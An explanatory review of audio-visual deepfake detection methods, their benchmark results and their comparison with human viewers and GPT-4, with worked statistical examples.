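After training, AVH-Align gives every frame of a new video a score for how badly sound and picture fit. It combines these scores with the log-sum-exp function, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, which is dominated by the largest values. In an invented example, two clips have 50 frames each. One clip has a single frame with a mismatch score of 6 and 49 frames with a score of 0, while every frame in the other scores 0.12. The average is 0.12 for both, but log-sum-exp gives about 6.1 for the first and 4.0 for the second. Averaging could hide a forgery that alters one word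 in a long statement, and log-sum-exp makes such a change harder to hide. However, a brief fault in an authentic recording also has a large effect on the result.

SpeechForensics and AVH-Align learn only from real videos, so neither can learn accidental differences between the real and fake clips in a training set. Real videos are also enough to set the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate, but measuring how many fakes get past it requires testing on forgeries.

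### Regenerating the lips from the sound

A detector can also turn the soundtrack back into a picture. Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues (2022), in *Lip Sync Matters*, do this with a variant of Wav2Lip, the lip-sync program behind many of the forgeries in FakeAVCeleb. Their detector, AV-Lip-Sync, works in four steps:

1. It cuts the mouth region out of the video.
2. It uses the soundtrack to animate a still face, which gives a second sequence of lips that fits the sound.
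3. It passes both sequences through the same lip-reading network, which turns each frame into 512 numbers, and takes the absolute difference frame by frame.
4. It passes the differences to a classifier, which labels the video real or fake.

The Wav2Lip variant can animate the lips from noisy speech, so background noise should affect it less than it would affect a direct comparison with the sound. But unlike SpeechForensics and AVH-Align, the classifier needs labelled forgeries for training. Shahzad and colleagues trained it on 4,000 real and 17,050 fake videos and tested it on sets of 70 real and 70 fake clips.

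| Forgery in FakeAVCeleb | Share of fakes caught |
|---|---|
| Face swap (Faceswap) | 76% |
| Face swap (FSGAN) | 69% |
| Lips regenerated (Wav2Lip) | 96% |
| Faceswap, then Wav2Lip | 100% |
| FSGAN, then Wav2Lip | 99% |

These results are odd if the detector measures a mismatch between lips and voice. Wav2Lip fits the lips to the sound, so its forgeries should resemble the regenerated lips more closely than face swaps do and be harder to catch. But the classifier was trained on many Wav2Lip forgeries and may have learned to recognise the mouths Wav2Lip generates. Shahzad and colleagues instead argue that forged lips differ more from the regenerated ones than real lips do, but their test can't distinguish between the two explanations. *AV-Lip-Sync+* (Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor to this detector that uses AV-HuBERT.

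### Comparing two transcripts

A forensic analyst may find transcripts more useful than a similarity score. In *Lost in Translation*, Bohacek and Farid (2024) run speech recognition on the soundtrack alone and automatic lip-reading on the picture alone, and compare the two transcripts. The transcripts differed significantly more in lip-sync forgeries than in authentic videos. They tested the method on their own dataset and on fakes from outside the laboratory.

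*DiMoDif* (2024) expresses the difference between such transcripts as a percentage. It counts the character deletions and insertions needed to turn one text into the other and divides that by the combined length of the two, so identical texts score 0% and completely different ones 100%. Suppose the speech recogniser produces "meet me at noon" and the lip-reader "beat me at noon". Changing two letters takes two deletions and two insertions, and the texts have 30 characters between them, including spaces, so the difference is about 13%. The video could easily be authentic, since *m* and *b* look the same on the lips. Because lip-reading errors like this raise the percentage for real videos, the detector has to look for much larger differences.

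Liang and colleagues also transcribed lip movements to find out what the AV-HuBERT embeddings contain. The text from the lips was close to the text from the sound in real videos, but was often nonsense in fakes. This suggests that forged mouths often fail to form recognisable words, even when each frame looks convincing.

Transcripts leave out timing and the exact shape of the mouth, and they require a speech recogniser and a lip-reader for the language spoken. Comparing embeddings seems to depend less on the language. Liang and colleagues' method achieved an AUC of at least 97% on FaceForensics++ in every language group they tested, including Arabic, Russian and Tagalog, even though AV-HuBERT was trained mostly on English.

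### Forgeries that match

All of these methods would fail on a face swap that kept the original sound and perfectly preserved the lip movements, because there would be no mismatch to measure. Their accuracy should fall towards guessing as face swaps get closer to this, but actual programs don't preserve the movements perfectly. SpeechForensics reached AUCs of 93.9% and 96.0% on the two kinds of face swap in FakeAVCeleb, so those programs must have distorted the lip movements while redrawing the face. On FaceForensics++, its AUC was 99.4% for one face-swap program and 91.1% for another. Liang and colleagues think the second was harder to detect because it uses the positions of the original speaker's facial features, which may preserve the shape of the lips more precisely.

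Lip-sync forgeries are also a problem because their makers aim for a good match, and some measure it with the same tools as the detectors. *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (2020), which introduced Wav2Lip, uses SyncNet to evaluate Wav2Lip's output. Zong and colleagues note that such programs learn to correct exactly the kind of offset that a coarse synchrony check tests for. According to *Lips Are Lying* (2024), existing detectors often lose much of their accuracy on lip-sync forgeries or fail altogether.

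Liang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a cut-down version of their detector, SpeechForensics. Like SyncNet, this version compares five frames with 0.2 seconds of sound. Its AUC on Wav2Lip forgeries was 0.10%, which means that in almost every pairing of a fake with a real video, the fake appeared better synchronised. The full version scored 100% on the same forgeries. Wav2Lip had evidently matched the lips to the sound moment by moment without reproducing the longer patterns of real speech.

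An AUC near zero is still informative. If the cut-down detector treated an unusually good match as suspicious, its AUC on these forgeries would be 99.9%. But its AUCs on the two kinds of face swap would fall from 69.3% and 85.4% to 30.7% and 14.6%, so its user would have to know in advance which kind of forgery to expect.

Longer context may not be enough against newer forgeries. Wei (2026), in *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-visual Pseudo-fakes*, tested AVH-Align on TalkingHeadBench, a collection that includes forgeries from diffusion models, a recent type of image and video generator. The AUC was 28.5%, so here too AVH-Align tended to rate the fakes as better matched than the real videos. Wei attributes this to mismatches too slight for AVH-Align to detect.

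Wei addresses this by training a detector on artificial examples of slight mismatches. For 0.5 to 1.5 seconds of a real video, the software blends in a copy of the face shifted by two frames, or a copy of the sound shifted by 20 to 50 milliseconds. It also splices in similar-looking frames from elsewhere in the clip. A detector trained on these examples reached 77.8% on TalkingHeadBench. Blending and splicing also disturb the picture and sound themselves, so the improvement may not come only from better detection of mismatches between lips and voice.

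Authentic videos can also fail the test. In dubbed interviews, and in news footage where a narrator talks over a person speaking on screen, the lips do not match the voice. The detector has nothing to compare during a pause, and Liang and colleagues expect long silences and loud background music to lower its accuracy.

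## How do detectors combine synchrony with other evidence?

A synchrony check can miss a forgery whose lips fit the voice, and it can flag a genuine video with a dubbed soundtrack. Most audio-visual detectors therefore also check for traces that face-forgery software can leave in the picture, such as a faint seam around a swapped face or smeared teeth, and traces that voice synthesis can leave in the sound, such as unnatural intonation. To combine these traces with the mismatch between lips and voice, developers can take a vote among separate detectors, join the detectors' embeddings before the final decision, or use cross-attention, a calculation that uses each channel to interpret the other.

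### Votes, averages and the highest score

Suppose a sound detector puts the probability that a video is fake at 0.1, a picture detector at 0.4 and a synchrony detector at 0.9. A score above 0.5 counts as fake. Averaging the scores gives 0.47, so the video is labelled real. A majority vote also labels it real, because only one score is above 0.5. Taking the maximum gives 0.9, so the video is labelled fake.

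The right answer depends on where the video came from. If a forger laid an old recording of a politician over footage of another speech, the sound and picture would each be authentic, and only the mismatch between them would reveal the forgery. Taking the maximum of the three scores would correctly flag this video. But an honestly dubbed interview could produce the same scores, and the maximum would wrongly flag it as forged.

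To compare the drawbacks, assume each detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and catches 90% of the forgeries that leave its kind of evidence. If a forgery leaves no such evidence, the detector flags it 5% of the time, as it would a real video. Assume also that the detectors' errors are independent.

| Rule | Real videos called fake | Fakes caught, evidence for one detector | Evidence for two | Evidence for all three |
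|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 14.3% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 9% | 82% | 97% |

Taking the maximum roughly triples the false alarms of a single detector. A majority vote nearly eliminates them, but it misses most forgeries that leave only one kind of evidence. A developer could bring the maximum's false alarm rate back to 5% by raising each detector's threshold until its own rate was 1.7%, but more fakes would then be missed. In practice the errors are not independent, since a poor recording can disturb all three detectors at once. If the false alarms always coincided, both rules would give a rate of 5%.

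When a system averages three detectors' scores, its false alarm rate depends on how high the scores are as well as how often they pass 0.5, so developers have to measure it on real videos. A false alarm from one detector often won't bring the average to the 0.5 threshold, because even if that detector gives a real video a score of 1.0, the other two scores must add up to at least 0.5.

SAVe, the detector by Shahzad and colleagues, averages the scores' log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and converts the result back to a probability. In the example this again gives 0.47. If the synchrony score rose to 0.99, the plain average would be just under 0.50, but the log-odds average would give 0.66. A score close to 1 can therefore outweigh two mildly reassuring ones.

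### AVTENet's three branches

*AVTENet* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2023) compares several of these rules on the same videos. Its detector has three branches, each a transformer, a neural network that relates each part of its input to the other parts. The picture branch cuts the video into small blocks a few frames long, relates the blocks within each moment, and then relates the moments to one another. The sound branch cuts a spectrogram, an image of the energy at each pitch over time, into overlapping squares. The joint branch passes images of the lips and the sound through AV-HuBERT together.

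Hashmi and colleagues trained the picture, sound and joint branches separately, each with its own labels. They labelled authentic footage with a cloned voice as real for the picture branch and as fake for the other two. The joint branch learned from labelled forgeries, so it may use traces other than poor synchrony.

The tests used the same 70 real videos throughout and 70 fakes of each type, all from FakeAVCeleb. The first row of the table gives the false alarm rate, and the other rows give the share of fakes caught.

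| Videos | Picture branch | Sound branch | Joint branch | Majority vote | Weighted scores | Joined embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real videos called fake | 13% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 9% | 3% |
| Face swap (Faceswap), real sound | 100% | 0% | 74% | 74% | 93% | 93% |
| Face swap (FSGAN), real sound | 96% | 0% | 90% | 86% | 93% | 93% |
| Authentic picture, cloned voice | 13% | 97% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
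| Lips regenerated (Wav2Lip) | 97% | 56% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The picture branch caught all 70 Faceswap forgeries, but the majority vote missed 18 of them. The sound branch could not flag a video with real sound, so the vote succeeded only when both other branches flagged it. Averaging the three scores gave almost the same results as voting.

Hashmi and colleagues did not test the maximum, but we can work out how it would have performed from their results. The vote produced no false alarms, so no two branches flagged the same real video. The maximum would therefore have flagged all nine of the picture branch's false alarms and all three of the joint branch's, which together make up 17% of the real videos. But it would also have caught every Faceswap forgery and at least 96% of each of the other types.

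The rules in the last two columns learn from training data. One learns a weight for each branch's score, and the other learns a weight for every number in the three embeddings. Joining the embeddings gave the best balance, although its 3% false alarm rate amounts to only two videos. The training set also included fakes from every tool used in the test. On DFDC, without retraining, this version of AVTENet had an AUC of 64.1% overall and 83.8% on the clips with frontal faces.

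### Why joined embeddings need cross-attention

A weighted sum of joined embeddings cannot detect a mismatch unless an earlier step has compared the sound with the picture. Suppose one number is 1 when the sound is an *m* and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when the lips are closed and 0 otherwise. With weights *a* and *b*, the two matched combinations score *a* + *b* and 0, while the two mismatched ones score *a* and *b*. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b*, so no threshold has both mismatched scores above it and both matched scores below it.

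In AVTENet, AV-HuBERT compares the sound with the picture. Hashmi and colleagues also tried a joint branch without AV-HuBERT, which joined embeddings from the kinds of network used in the other two branches. When the detector joined the embeddings of all three branches, its accuracy on cloned voices over authentic footage fell from 96% to 52%. The lack of a comparison cannot fully explain the drop, because the sound branch alone scored 99% on those clips. The final layer must have given the sound too little weight, perhaps because only 430 of the joint branch's 18,239 training fakes had an authentic picture.

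Cross-attention makes the comparison part of the network. For each video frame *t*, the network calculates a list of numbers called a query, *q*ₜ. For each moment of sound *s*, it calculates a key, *k*ₛ, and a value, *u*ₛ. The relevance of that sound to that frame is

*w*ₜₛ = exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ₛ) / Σᵣ exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ᵣ),

usually after dividing the products by a constant. The network then adds up the values, each multiplied by its relevance. If the products for three moments of sound are 2, 0 and 0, the relevances are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the summary for that frame consists mostly of the first sound. Later layers receive this summary along with the frame's own embedding and can respond to the combination. The same calculation in the other direction gives each moment of sound a summary of the relevant lip movements.

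Some video generators use cross-attention to fit facial motion to speech. The detector in *X-AVDT* runs a video backwards through such a generator, a procedure called inversion, and uses the generator's cross-attention to measure how well sound and motion fit. It also uses the visible discrepancies that inversion introduces.

### AVFF: predicting one channel from the other

Oorloff, Koppisetti and colleagues (2024), in *AVFF*, first train a network on real videos alone, by hiding parts of each channel and having the network fill them in from the other. *AVFF* uses clips of 3.2 seconds, each with 16 video frames. The first stage works as follows:

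1. The network divides the clip into eight slices of 0.4 seconds and turns the picture and the sound of each slice into embeddings.
2. It hides the sound in half the slices and the picture in the other half, so every slice keeps one channel.
3. One small network predicts the hidden picture embeddings from the sound, and another predicts the hidden sound embeddings from the picture.
4. Two further networks reconstruct the frames and the sound from the mixture of actual and predicted embeddings.

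The reconstruction loss covers only the hidden parts, so the network cannot reduce it by copying its input. If the sound in a slice is a long "ah", for example, the predicted picture should show an open mouth. A contrastive objective also brings the sound and picture embeddings of the same clip closer together. At only five frames per second, AVFF can miss a brief lip closure, so it probably depends on coarser correspondences than SyncNet does.

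In the second stage, Oorloff and colleagues train a classifier on real and fake videos from FakeAVCeleb, with none of the sound or picture hidden. For each channel, the classifier receives both the actual embedding and the one predicted from the other channel. The two should agree in a real video but may differ in a forged one.

AVFF reached an AUC of 99.1% on FakeAVCeleb. Removing the predicted embeddings from the classifier's input lowered this to 97.6%. Filling hidden parts with a generic placeholder during the first stage, instead of a prediction from the other channel, lowered the AUC to 93.1%. Learning to predict one channel from the other therefore mattered more than giving the predictions to the classifier.

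Oorloff and colleagues also trained AVFF five times, leaving out one category of forgery each time and testing on it. The AUC was 92.4% for cloned voices over authentic footage and at least 98.2% for the other categories. The omitted forgeries were still partly familiar to the model, because each category used Wav2Lip or the voice-cloning tool, and both tools also appeared in categories that remained in the training data.

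AVFF needs both channels, and Oorloff and colleagues expect trouble with delayed sound, several speakers, or a hand or mask over the mouth.

### Training on home-made imitation fakes

A developer can also make imitation fakes from real videos and train a detector to recognise them. Because the imitations don't come from a particular forgery tool, the detector cannot learn any one tool's peculiarities. *Audio-Visual Deepfake Detection With Local Temporal Inconsistencies* (2025) made them by changing short stretches of a video in time, and two methods from 2026 extend the idea.

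SAVe uses three kinds of imitation to teach its picture branches. The software makes two copies of a real frame with slightly different colours, sharpness or geometry, and blends them:

imitation = *M* × first copy + (1 − *M*) × second copy,

where *M* is a soft-edged mask that is close to 1 inside a chosen region and 0 outside it. The region is the whole face for one branch, the lips for another, and the mouth, jaw and chin for the third. Both copies show the same person at the same moment, so the only differences left to learn are seams and changes in colour or texture. A fourth branch measures synchrony with the alignment network from AVH-Align.

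Shahzad and colleagues trained the branches on real videos from LipSyncTIMIT, a dataset made for research on lip-sync forgeries, and tested them on FakeAVCeleb. On Faceswap forgeries, the lip branch had an AUC of 93% and the synchrony branch 69%. On cloned voices over authentic footage, the lip branch scored 51%, about chance, and the synchrony branch 94%. The branches complement each other, but Shahzad and colleagues don't report a combined score for this test on unfamiliar data.

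Combining the branches made the results worse when the detector was trained and tested on LipSyncTIMIT. The synchrony branch alone had an AUC of 99% on the original videos and 98% on heavily compressed ones, while averaging all four branches gave 96% and 77%. Heavy compression left the picture branches no better than chance, but they still made up three quarters of the average. On lip-sync forgeries from FakeAVCeleb, the average reached 99%, compared with 96% for synchrony alone and 100% for the whole-face branch. The best single branch beat the average in all three tests, though averaging protects against choosing the wrong one.

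Wei's method, AVPF, makes its imitations from the small time shifts and splices described earlier. Shifting only the face or only the sound creates a mismatch between the channels. Splicing moves picture and sound together, so they still match, and the only clue is a small jump within each channel. A detector trained on both kinds of imitation has to learn to recognize mismatches between the channels as well as jumps within them.

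Wei trained a detector on real celebrity interviews from VoxCeleb2 and imitations of them, then tested it on three forgery datasets, one of which, AVLips, contains lip-sync forgeries and real videos. The table lists the AUCs, including those for versions trained without one kind of imitation.

| Detector | FakeAVCeleb | AV-Deepfake1M | AVLips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechForensics | 98.8% | 68.2% | 92.4% | 86.5% |
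| AVH-Align | 94.6% | 83.5% | 86.6% | 88.2% |
| AVPF | 97.8% | 89.2% | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| AVPF without shifted faces | 81.7% | 84.3% | 77.5% | 81.2% |
| AVPF without shifted sound | 97.1% | 87.7% | 97.7% | 94.2% |
| AVPF without splices | 97.9% | 79.5% | 95.4% | 90.9% |

Shifted faces contributed most, and shifted sound contributed very little. Splices helped mainly on AV-Deepfake1M, whose forgeries are short edits inside genuine videos. The average gain over AVH-Align was 6.7 points. The real videos in FakeAVCeleb come from VoxCeleb2, so that test was somewhat familiar, but AVH-Align had the same advantage.

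Imitations can also supplement real forgeries in training. A version of AVH-Align trained on labelled fakes from FakeAVCeleb had an AUC of 57.7% on AV-Deepfake1M. Adding Wei's imitations raised this to 73.2%.

### Finding a short edit in a genuine video

A forger may need to change only one word. *Pindrop it!* (2025) describes a successor to AV-Deepfake1M in which software deletes, inserts or replaces single words and then refits the lips and expression to the new speech. In AV-Deepfake1M itself, the average altered passage lasts 0.33 seconds, which is about eight frames, or 3% of a ten-second clip.

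To locate an altered passage, a detector has to give its start and end. *Not made for each other* (2020) measured the mismatch between sound and picture in one-second chunks. That is too coarse for LAV-DF, a collection of partly forged videos in which 89% of the altered passages are shorter than a second.

Anshul, Gopal and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Modal and Cross-Modal Synchronization for Audio-Visual Deepfake Detection and Temporal Localization*, first train a network on the timing of real videos. For each frame, the network compares the picture with the sound at 31 time offsets, up to 0.6 seconds either way. It also compares the picture with itself and the sound with itself to learn how each normally changes over time.

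A second network then considers possible passages. It fills in a grid in which each cell stands for one start time and one duration, and the number in the cell is its confidence that this passage is forged. There is one grid for the picture, one for the sound and one for the two together. The network merges them with weights that it calculates separately for each cell, so the sound can count more for one passage and the picture for another. A final step blends the merged grid with the joint one:

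final confidence = *w* × joint confidence + (1 − *w*) × merged confidence.

The detector keeps the most confident passages and discards weaker ones that overlap them.

Researchers score the result by overlap, which is the time the reported and true passages share divided by the total time they cover. If the true edit runs from 4.0 to 4.4 seconds and the detector reports 4.1 to 4.5, they share 0.3 seconds and cover 0.5, so the overlap is 60%. A reported passage counts as correct only if it reaches the required overlap. The table gives average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the altered passages and reports few false ones.

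| Dataset and version | 50% overlap | 75% overlap | 95% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAV-DF, timing network unchanged | 87.4% | 66.8% | 5.7% |
| LAV-DF, timing network retrained | 97.8% | 86.3% | 8.9% |
| AV-Deepfake1M, timing network unchanged | 23.4% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| AV-Deepfake1M, timing network retrained | 95.1% | 67.0% | 0.3% |

Anshul and colleagues say their timing network has the advantage of needing no retraining on forgeries. On AV-Deepfake1M, however, the method hardly worked without retraining, and they report that retraining affected how well the detector generalises. An older method, UMMAFormer, did better on LAV-DF, with 95.5% at the 75% overlap requirement. The near-zero figures in the last column are less bad than they look, because an error of one frame at either end of an eight-frame edit already reduces the overlap to below 90%.

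*Next-Frame Feature Prediction for Multimodal Deepfake Detection and Temporal Localization* (Anshul, Gopal and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, describes a detector that predicts each frame's embedding from the preceding frames. It then uses cross-attention to compare the prediction with the actual embedding, within a window of nine frames. It makes separate predictions for the picture, the sound and the two together, so it can detect a splice when the picture or sound continues unexpectedly, even if the new lips and voice match. *DiMoDif* detects only mismatches between picture and sound, by comparing lip-reading and speech-recognition features frame by frame.

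### What the second channel adds

One of the AVTENet test sets contained equal numbers of fakes with only the sound altered, only the picture altered, and both altered. The picture branch scored 80%, the sound branch 84% and the joint branch 98%. Much of the joint branch's gain comes from the design of the test. A third of the fakes had an unaltered picture, and another third had unaltered sound. Since half the clips were real, even a perfect single-channel detector should score only about 83%.

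Anshul and colleagues trained their timing-based detector on different parts of its evidence and tested each version on FakeAVCeleb:

| Evidence used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Picture embeddings | 39.6% |
| Features from comparing picture with sound | 53.8% |
| Sound embeddings | 81.9% |
| All three | 88.0% |

Adding the picture and its comparison with the sound to a sound-only detector raised the AUC by six points. But the sound-only AUC is suspiciously high. Of the 19,500 fakes in FakeAVCeleb, 9,000 keep their real sound, and a sound-only detector should do no better than chance on those. If the test clips had the same mix, such a detector's AUC should not exceed about 77%. Either the mix was different or the detector had learned some accidental difference between the soundtracks of real and fake clips.

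The complete detector also relied heavily on sound. When Anshul and colleagues left fakes with real sound and an altered picture out of the training data, the AUC on those fakes fell to near chance, although the detector could still use the picture and the comparison between picture and sound. However, the AUC reached 99.0% on KoDF, a Korean collection whose test forgeries also keep real sound. The KoDF result depended on which real videos were used to train the timing network, and it was 70.1% with British television footage instead of VoxCeleb2.

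## Do audio-visual detectors beat people on the same videos?

At least three studies have tested people and audio-visual detectors on the same videos, and the detectors made fewer mistakes each time. AVTENet beat viewers by 32 percentage points in one comparison and by 17 in another. All three studies scored both people and detectors by the percentage of correct answers, rather than comparing a detector's AUC with a viewer's accuracy. But the detectors had trained on thousands of forgeries made with the same tools as the test clips, and the viewers had no comparable practice.

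### Forty clips, 110 people and five detectors

In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), Hashmi and colleagues recruited viewers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Viewers earned a flat $10 for judging 40 FakeAVCeleb clips twice, which took about half an hour. Of the 20 fake clips, 8 had a forged picture and a cloned voice, 8 had only a forged picture, and 4 had only a cloned voice.

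Members of the same research group built four of the five detectors: AV-Lip-Sync, AV-Lip-Sync+, AVTENet and CNN-Ensemble. CNN-Ensemble takes a majority vote among a sound network, a picture network and a joint network. Other researchers built the fifth, LipForensics, which uses only the picture. The viewers' error rates in the table come from Hashmi and colleagues' 2026 paper on repeated viewing, which almost certainly used the same data.

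| Judge | Fakes caught, of 20 | Real clips called fake, of 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers, first round (average) | 10.2 | 4.9 | 63.3% |
| Viewers, second round (average) | 12.2 | 5.0 | 68.0% |
| AV-Lip-Sync | 19 | 4 | 87.5% |
| LipForensics | 19 | 2 | 92.5% |
| AV-Lip-Sync+ | 20 | 1 | 97.5% |
| CNN-Ensemble | 19 | 0 | 97.5% |
| AVTENet | 19 | 0 | 97.5% |

Hashmi and colleagues compare the detectors with the viewers' average over both rounds, 65.64%. The first round alone is a fairer comparison, because by the second round viewers had already seen the right answer for every clip. The detectors beat the first-round average by 24 to 34 percentage points. Viewers' first-round scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 points. If those scores followed a bell curve, about three of the 110 viewers would have matched AV-Lip-Sync, and at most one would have matched the best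 detectors.

Most of the detectors' lead over viewers came from the fakes. The detectors caught nearly all of them, and viewers caught about half. On the 20 real clips, AV-Lip-Sync was hardly better than people, wrongly flagging 4 while the average viewer flagged 5.

The viewers' lean towards "real" cost them very little. Their first-round error rates correspond to a *d′* of 0.72. On a balanced test, a judge with that *d′* and no lean either way would have an accuracy of

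Φ(*d′*/2) = Φ(0.36) ≈ 64%,

where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The viewers' 63.3% is within a point of that, so being more suspicious would hardly have helped them.

Hashmi and colleagues suggest that fatigue is one reason people did worse than software. But viewers were more accurate in the second half of the session, so fatigue probably mattered little, unless the feedback more than made up for it.

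Viewers who had read a warning were not significantly more accurate, though they seemed somewhat more confident. This is weak evidence about warnings in general. The other viewers also knew that half the clips were fake and saw the right answer each time, so they were on their guard too. With 55 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect smaller than about five points.

When viewers answered "fake", they also said which channel the forger had altered. Of all their answers, 16% were "both", 15% "picture only" and 10% "sound only", while the true shares were 20%, 20% and 10%. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that viewers had trouble naming the altered channel and tended to blame the picture even when the sound was fake. The totals alone can't show this, because the share of "sound only" answers matched the true share, though viewers may have given those answers for the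 wrong clips.

The workers in the study by Soprano and colleagues often blamed the wrong channel, and they found it especially hard to recognise when both sound and picture were forged. Workers who flagged a video could still agree on roughly when the suspicious passage occurred, so they may have noticed something odd without knowing whether they had seen or heard it. Neither study had the detectors identify the altered channel, so there is no machine result to compare with the workers' answers.

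### What forty clips can show

Hashmi and colleagues ran a t-test for each detector, and the largest p-value was about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Judging by the size of the t-values, the tests allowed for differences between viewers but not between clips. They show that another 110 people like these would almost certainly have done worse than the detectors on the same 40 clips, but not how the detectors would do on another 40. Quadrupling the number of viewers would have roughly doubled the t-values without adding any information about other clips.

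The uncertainty about other clips is much larger. A 95% confidence interval for a detector that gets 39 of 40 right contains every true accuracy *p* that satisfies

|39/40 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40).

This is the Wilson interval, and it runs from about 87% to 99.6%. It runs from 80% to 97% for LipForensics, which got 37 right, and from 74% to 95% for AV-Lip-Sync, which got 35 right. The viewers' average is below all of these ranges, so the detectors' lead would be unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of clips if the clips were a random sample of FakeAVCeleb. However, Hashmi and colleagues picked them by hand. They balanced the selection by sex and type of forgery but give no other rule for choosing clips, and no confidence interval can correct for that.

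Forty clips are also too few to rank the detectors. The best detector got four more clips right than the worst. Even if they disagreed on no other clips, one of two equally good detectors would get all four right by chance one time in eight.

Hashmi and colleagues credit much of the detectors' success to combining sound and picture. Yet LipForensics, which uses only the picture, got two more clips right than AV-Lip-Sync, which checks the lips against the voice. A difference of two clips could easily be luck, so it doesn't show that the picture is enough, but it also doesn't support the idea that checking synchrony explains the detectors' lead over people.

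LipForensics also did better than a picture-only detector should. Four of the 20 fakes combined a cloned voice with an authentic picture, but it caught 19 fakes, so it must have caught at least 3 of those 4. It called 2 of the 20 real clips fake, and at that rate it would flag 3 or more of 4 authentic pictures by chance only about once in 270 tries. Adding the cloned voice may have left compression traces in the frames, or the published figures may contain a mistake.

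The order is reversed in a larger table of detectors that Hashmi and colleagues published with AVTENet. AV-Lip-Sync has an accuracy of 94%, while LipForensics has an accuracy of 76% and catches only 61% of the fakes. That catch rate is about what one would expect from a picture-only detector when a third of the fakes have an authentic picture, as in one of AVTENet's main test sets.

### A general-purpose model on the same clips

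In *How Good is ChatGPT at Audiovisual Deepfake Detection*, Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 clips to GPT-4, the model then behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Unlike the five detectors, GPT-4 had no special training on forgeries. They tried seven ways of asking, and accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 65%. The table shows five of the seven.

| Request to GPT-4 | Fakes called fake, of 20 | Real clips called fake, of 20 | Accuracy |
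|---|---|---|---|
| Is this real or AI-generated? | 4 | 3 | 52.5% |
| How probable is it that this is real? | 5 | 3 | 55.0% |
| How probable is it that this is AI-generated? | 12 | 9 | 57.5% |
| Are there traces of synthesis, and where? | 17 | 11 | 65.0% |
| Which of these ten faults does it have? | 18 | 12 | 65.0% |

The wording of the prompt mainly changed how often GPT-4 answered "fake". It flagged 21 clips when asked how likely a clip was to be AI-generated, but only 8 when asked the equivalent question of how likely it was to be real. The two most successful prompts both asked for faults, and GPT-4 then found them in more than half of the genuine clips.

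Shahzad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4, given a suitable prompt, performed on a par with people. The two had similar accuracy but made nearly opposite errors. People missed many fakes and labelled about a quarter of the real clips as fake. GPT-4, prompted with the list of ten faults, missed 2 fakes and labelled 12 of the 20 real clips as fake.

GPT-4 may not have done better than guessing. It got 26 out of 40 right (65%), with a 95% interval of about 49% to 78%. This was also the best result of seven attempts on the same clips, and picking the best of several attempts tends to overstate accuracy.

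GPT-4 analysed the clips mostly with standard image and sound measurements, such as blurriness or the share of silence in the speech, rather than with a network trained to recognise forgeries. It sometimes mistook a clean recording with long silences for a synthetic voice. It often based its overall verdict on the average of a picture score and a sound score, so an authentic picture could mask a forged voice, or the reverse. When Shahzad and colleagues asked all the questions in one session and mentioned only the "video", not the sound, GPT-4 declined to judge up to half of the clips. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

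### Thirty clips with sound, picture or both

Hashmi and colleagues had run a smaller comparison when they introduced AVTENet. They showed 24 viewers 30 hand-picked clips from FakeAVCeleb, 15 of them real and 15 with both picture and voice forged. Viewers judged the clips first from the sound alone, then from the silent picture, and finally from both together.

| Available evidence | Viewers | Detector |
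|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 58% | 77% (sound branch) |
| Picture only | 63% | 83% (picture branch) |
| Sound and picture | 76% | 93% (AVTENet) |

Both the sound and the picture were forged in every fake, so each fake could be detected from either one alone. This makes the comparison fairer than one that includes forgeries a single-channel detector can't catch. Viewers scored 13 points higher with both sound and picture than with the picture alone, and the detector scored 10 points higher.

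Adding sound probably helped the viewers less than their gain suggests, because they always judged sound and picture together last, after encountering every clip twice. When Cooke and colleagues compared the same clips with and without sound, sound added only about 5 points. A detector retains nothing about the clips between tests, so repetition doesn't inflate its gain.

AVTENet classified 28 of the 30 clips correctly (93%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 98%). Its 17-point lead over viewers is a difference of about five clips. In the 2024 comparison, which used 40 clips, AVTENet led by 32 points, mostly because viewers did worse. The later 30-clip test included fakes with only one forged channel, and each round began with clips that viewers could both see and hear. The two groups of viewers also differed, so it is hard to say which of these differences mattered.

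The choice of clips clearly affected the detector too. AVTENet's sound branch made 7 mistakes on these 30 clips but none on two other test sets of 140 clips each, whose fakes also had cloned voices and forged pictures. Hashmi and colleagues say they wanted a diverse and challenging selection, and these clips were challenging for the sound branch. Hand-picking doesn't always favour the software, but it makes the size of any lead hard to interpret.

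### SyncSpeech: the same face with other words

Testing how well people and software judge the match between lips and voice requires forgeries that differ from real videos in little else. Zong and colleagues built the SyncSpeech collection for this purpose. They took clips from LRS3, a set of TED talks, and replaced the speech with other real speech, either from a different speaker or from another clip of the same speaker. They left the picture unchanged in some fakes and used Wav2Lip in the others to regenerate the mouth to fit the new words. None of the voices are synthetic, so a detector can't succeed by recognising cloned speech.

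Their detector, C-MIND, takes two seconds of video at 25 frames per second. One encoder processes a grey-scale crop of the mouth and another processes the sound, and the software brings both outputs to the same length and size. At each moment *t* there is then one list of numbers for the sound, *a*ₜ, and one for the lips, *v*ₜ. C-MIND combines them into a longer list,

*c*ₜ = [*a*ₜ ; *v*ₜ ; *a*ₜ × *v*ₜ ; |*a*ₜ − *v*ₜ|],

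where the multiplication and the subtraction work number by number. It then condenses the whole sequence of these lists into a single one, from which a small classifier calculates the probability of forgery.

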